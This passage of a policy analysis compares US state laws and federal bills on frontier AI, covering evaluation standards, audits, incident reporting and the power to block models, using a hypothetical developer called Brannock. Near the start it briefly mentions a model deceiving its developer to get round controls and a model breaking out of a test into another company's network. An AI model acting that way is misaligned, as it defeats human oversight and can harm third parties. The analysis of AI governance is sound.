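The second route is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Brannock announced that its model couldn't attack a hospital, after 60 failures had ended at the token limit, the attorney general could call the statement misleading. Brannock would have a defence if its statement was in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A court would need some idea of what careful evaluators do, and a published standard would be an obvious place to look. Standards can therefore matter even when no law requires anyone to follow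 them, although neither route has much effect on a developer that makes few promises and few claims.

A worrying test result is not in itself an incident that the developer must report. The laws treat it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a model that broke out of a test and into another company's network would usually not count if nobody was hurt. Developers do have to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

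New York has the most room to tighten its rules. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably require developers to publish token limits and margins of error without a new law. Its stated powers do not include setting a score that a model must stay below.

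MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the three laws' shared approach as a de facto national standard. That approach spares companies conflicting state rules and lets them keep choosing the tests.

### Illinois requires an audit but names no evaluation standard

Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit whether they complied with the law's requirements on frameworks. This obligation begins in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer. Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

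In the engrossed bill, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the auditor's methods. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law includes the annual audit and the machine-readable summaries.

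The bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where it refers to established rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting. These rules can require an auditor to keep good records and take a fair sample of documents, but they don't cover how many attempts a hacking test needs or whether the model's safeguards should be on during it. AI auditing still has no agreed criteria of its own.

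Suppose Brannock's framework promises five attempts on each of 40 simulated networks, with a limit of 5 million tokens. The auditor reads the logs, finds all 200 attempts, confirms the limit and recalculates the 35% figure. Brannock has done everything it promised, so the auditor reports substantial compliance. The audit is accurate, but the test stopped too early to show what the model can do. A good auditor might say so in the description of methods, but the audit clause doesn't require it.

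The clause is still useful. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A finding that Brannock ran only 120 of its promised 200 attempts would give the attorney general evidence of a violation. This makes breaking a precise promise riskier, which also makes vague promises more attractive. Illinois could counter that by requiring frameworks to state basics such as the number of tasks, the token limit and the rule for acting on a score.

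Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, which expressly bars private lawsuits for violations.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

None of the federal proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

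The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing private verifiers. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain a verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. Brannock, with revenue of €2 billion, would need at most an annual compliance audit.

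The verifier would judge whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluation can help estimate the risk, but it can't show how many jobs, medicines or cheaper services would justify a given chance of 50 deaths. The bill would leave that political judgement to the verifier, a private firm that the developer hires.

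If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

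These deadlines favour quick tests. The laboratory trial with 153 novices ran from June to August 2025, so a similar study would take most of a final order's term. The Secretary would usually have to rely on benchmarks, simulations and any evidence the verifier had already collected.

Opinions on the July bill differed mostly over state law. The bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supported the bill, while Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this clause and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main proposals now before Congress would override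 stronger state laws.

The other two are newer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

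Anthropic circulated its own draft bill confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

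| Proposal | Who evaluates | What could block a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | A temporary emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House, since revised |
| FRONTIER, revised | A system set up by a new Commerce regulator, without binding federal safety standards | A government power to block dangerous models | Before Congress |
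| MONITOR | A system set up by a new Commerce regulator | Lack of approval, which every advanced model would need before release | Before Congress |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | A government power to block dangerous models, plus possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked, with revisions promised |

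The proposals differ most when a test is inconclusive, as many will be. They assign the burden of proof differently, which may affect safety more than any detail of the test. In the earlier example, a model scored 46%, with a margin of error that crossed the 50% threshold. Under Anthropic's draft or the July version of FRONTIER, the government has to make the case against the model, so the release would probably go ahead. Under MONITOR, the developer needs approval, so the same result could keep the model off the market until someone paid for more tasks.

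All of these proposals would also depend on skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan for compulsory testing before release by NIST's centre, CAISI, and warns that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

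### Voluntary tests or legal duties

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it is faster to set up. The White House had a framework two months after the order, whereas the Illinois audits start about 18 months after the governor signed the law. Most of SAFE AI would also take 18 months to begin, by which time developers will have released several more models.

A better argument is that developers may cooperate more if they expect help rather than a ban. They may then bring in the government while a model is still in training, which the order allows. A developer that expects a ban has a reason to test less rigorously and record little. A duty to evaluate can therefore produce worse evaluations unless it also sets requirements for elicitation and sample size, which arguably makes evaluation standards more important under a binding law than under a voluntary scheme.

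Classifying a benchmark keeps its questions out of training data and allows it to include methods of attack that would be dangerous to publish. This is a reason for a government agency to run the tests, but the agency could keep its questions just as secret if the tests were compulsory. The Federation's independent assessors could check such a benchmark for errors without making it public.

The first argument for legal duties is that a careless developer may never volunteer for testing. Under voluntary testing, officials also have no good response when a developer accepts the results and releases the model anyway. They can criticise the developer publicly, but if the benchmark is classified, they may be unable to say what they found.

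Some of the evidence that would help settle this already exists, though much of it is secret. The White House could publish how many models developers submitted each year, how many crossed the threshold, and how many developers then delayed a release or added safeguards. Publishing these numbers would not reveal any test questions. Suppose ten models cross the threshold in a year. If developers submit all ten and fix every serious problem before release, a legal duty would add little. If they submit only seven and release two of those with serious problems unfixed, a duty could change the outcome for five models.

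SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and justify material changes. Researchers can check whether the state laws make these frameworks vaguer by counting the numerical thresholds and specific tests in versions from before and after that date. A lower count afterward would suggest that penalties for breaking commitments discourage companies from making specific ones, although developers may have other reasons for removing details. Anthropic, for example, said that its old capability levels had proved too ambiguous.

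American developers sell the same models in the EU, which allows another comparison. If the AI Office evaluates a model already tested voluntarily in the United States and finds a dangerous ability that those tests missed or the developer left unaddressed, that would be strong evidence for compulsory access. If several such evaluations found nothing new, the case for voluntary testing would be much stronger, at least for the companies that take part.
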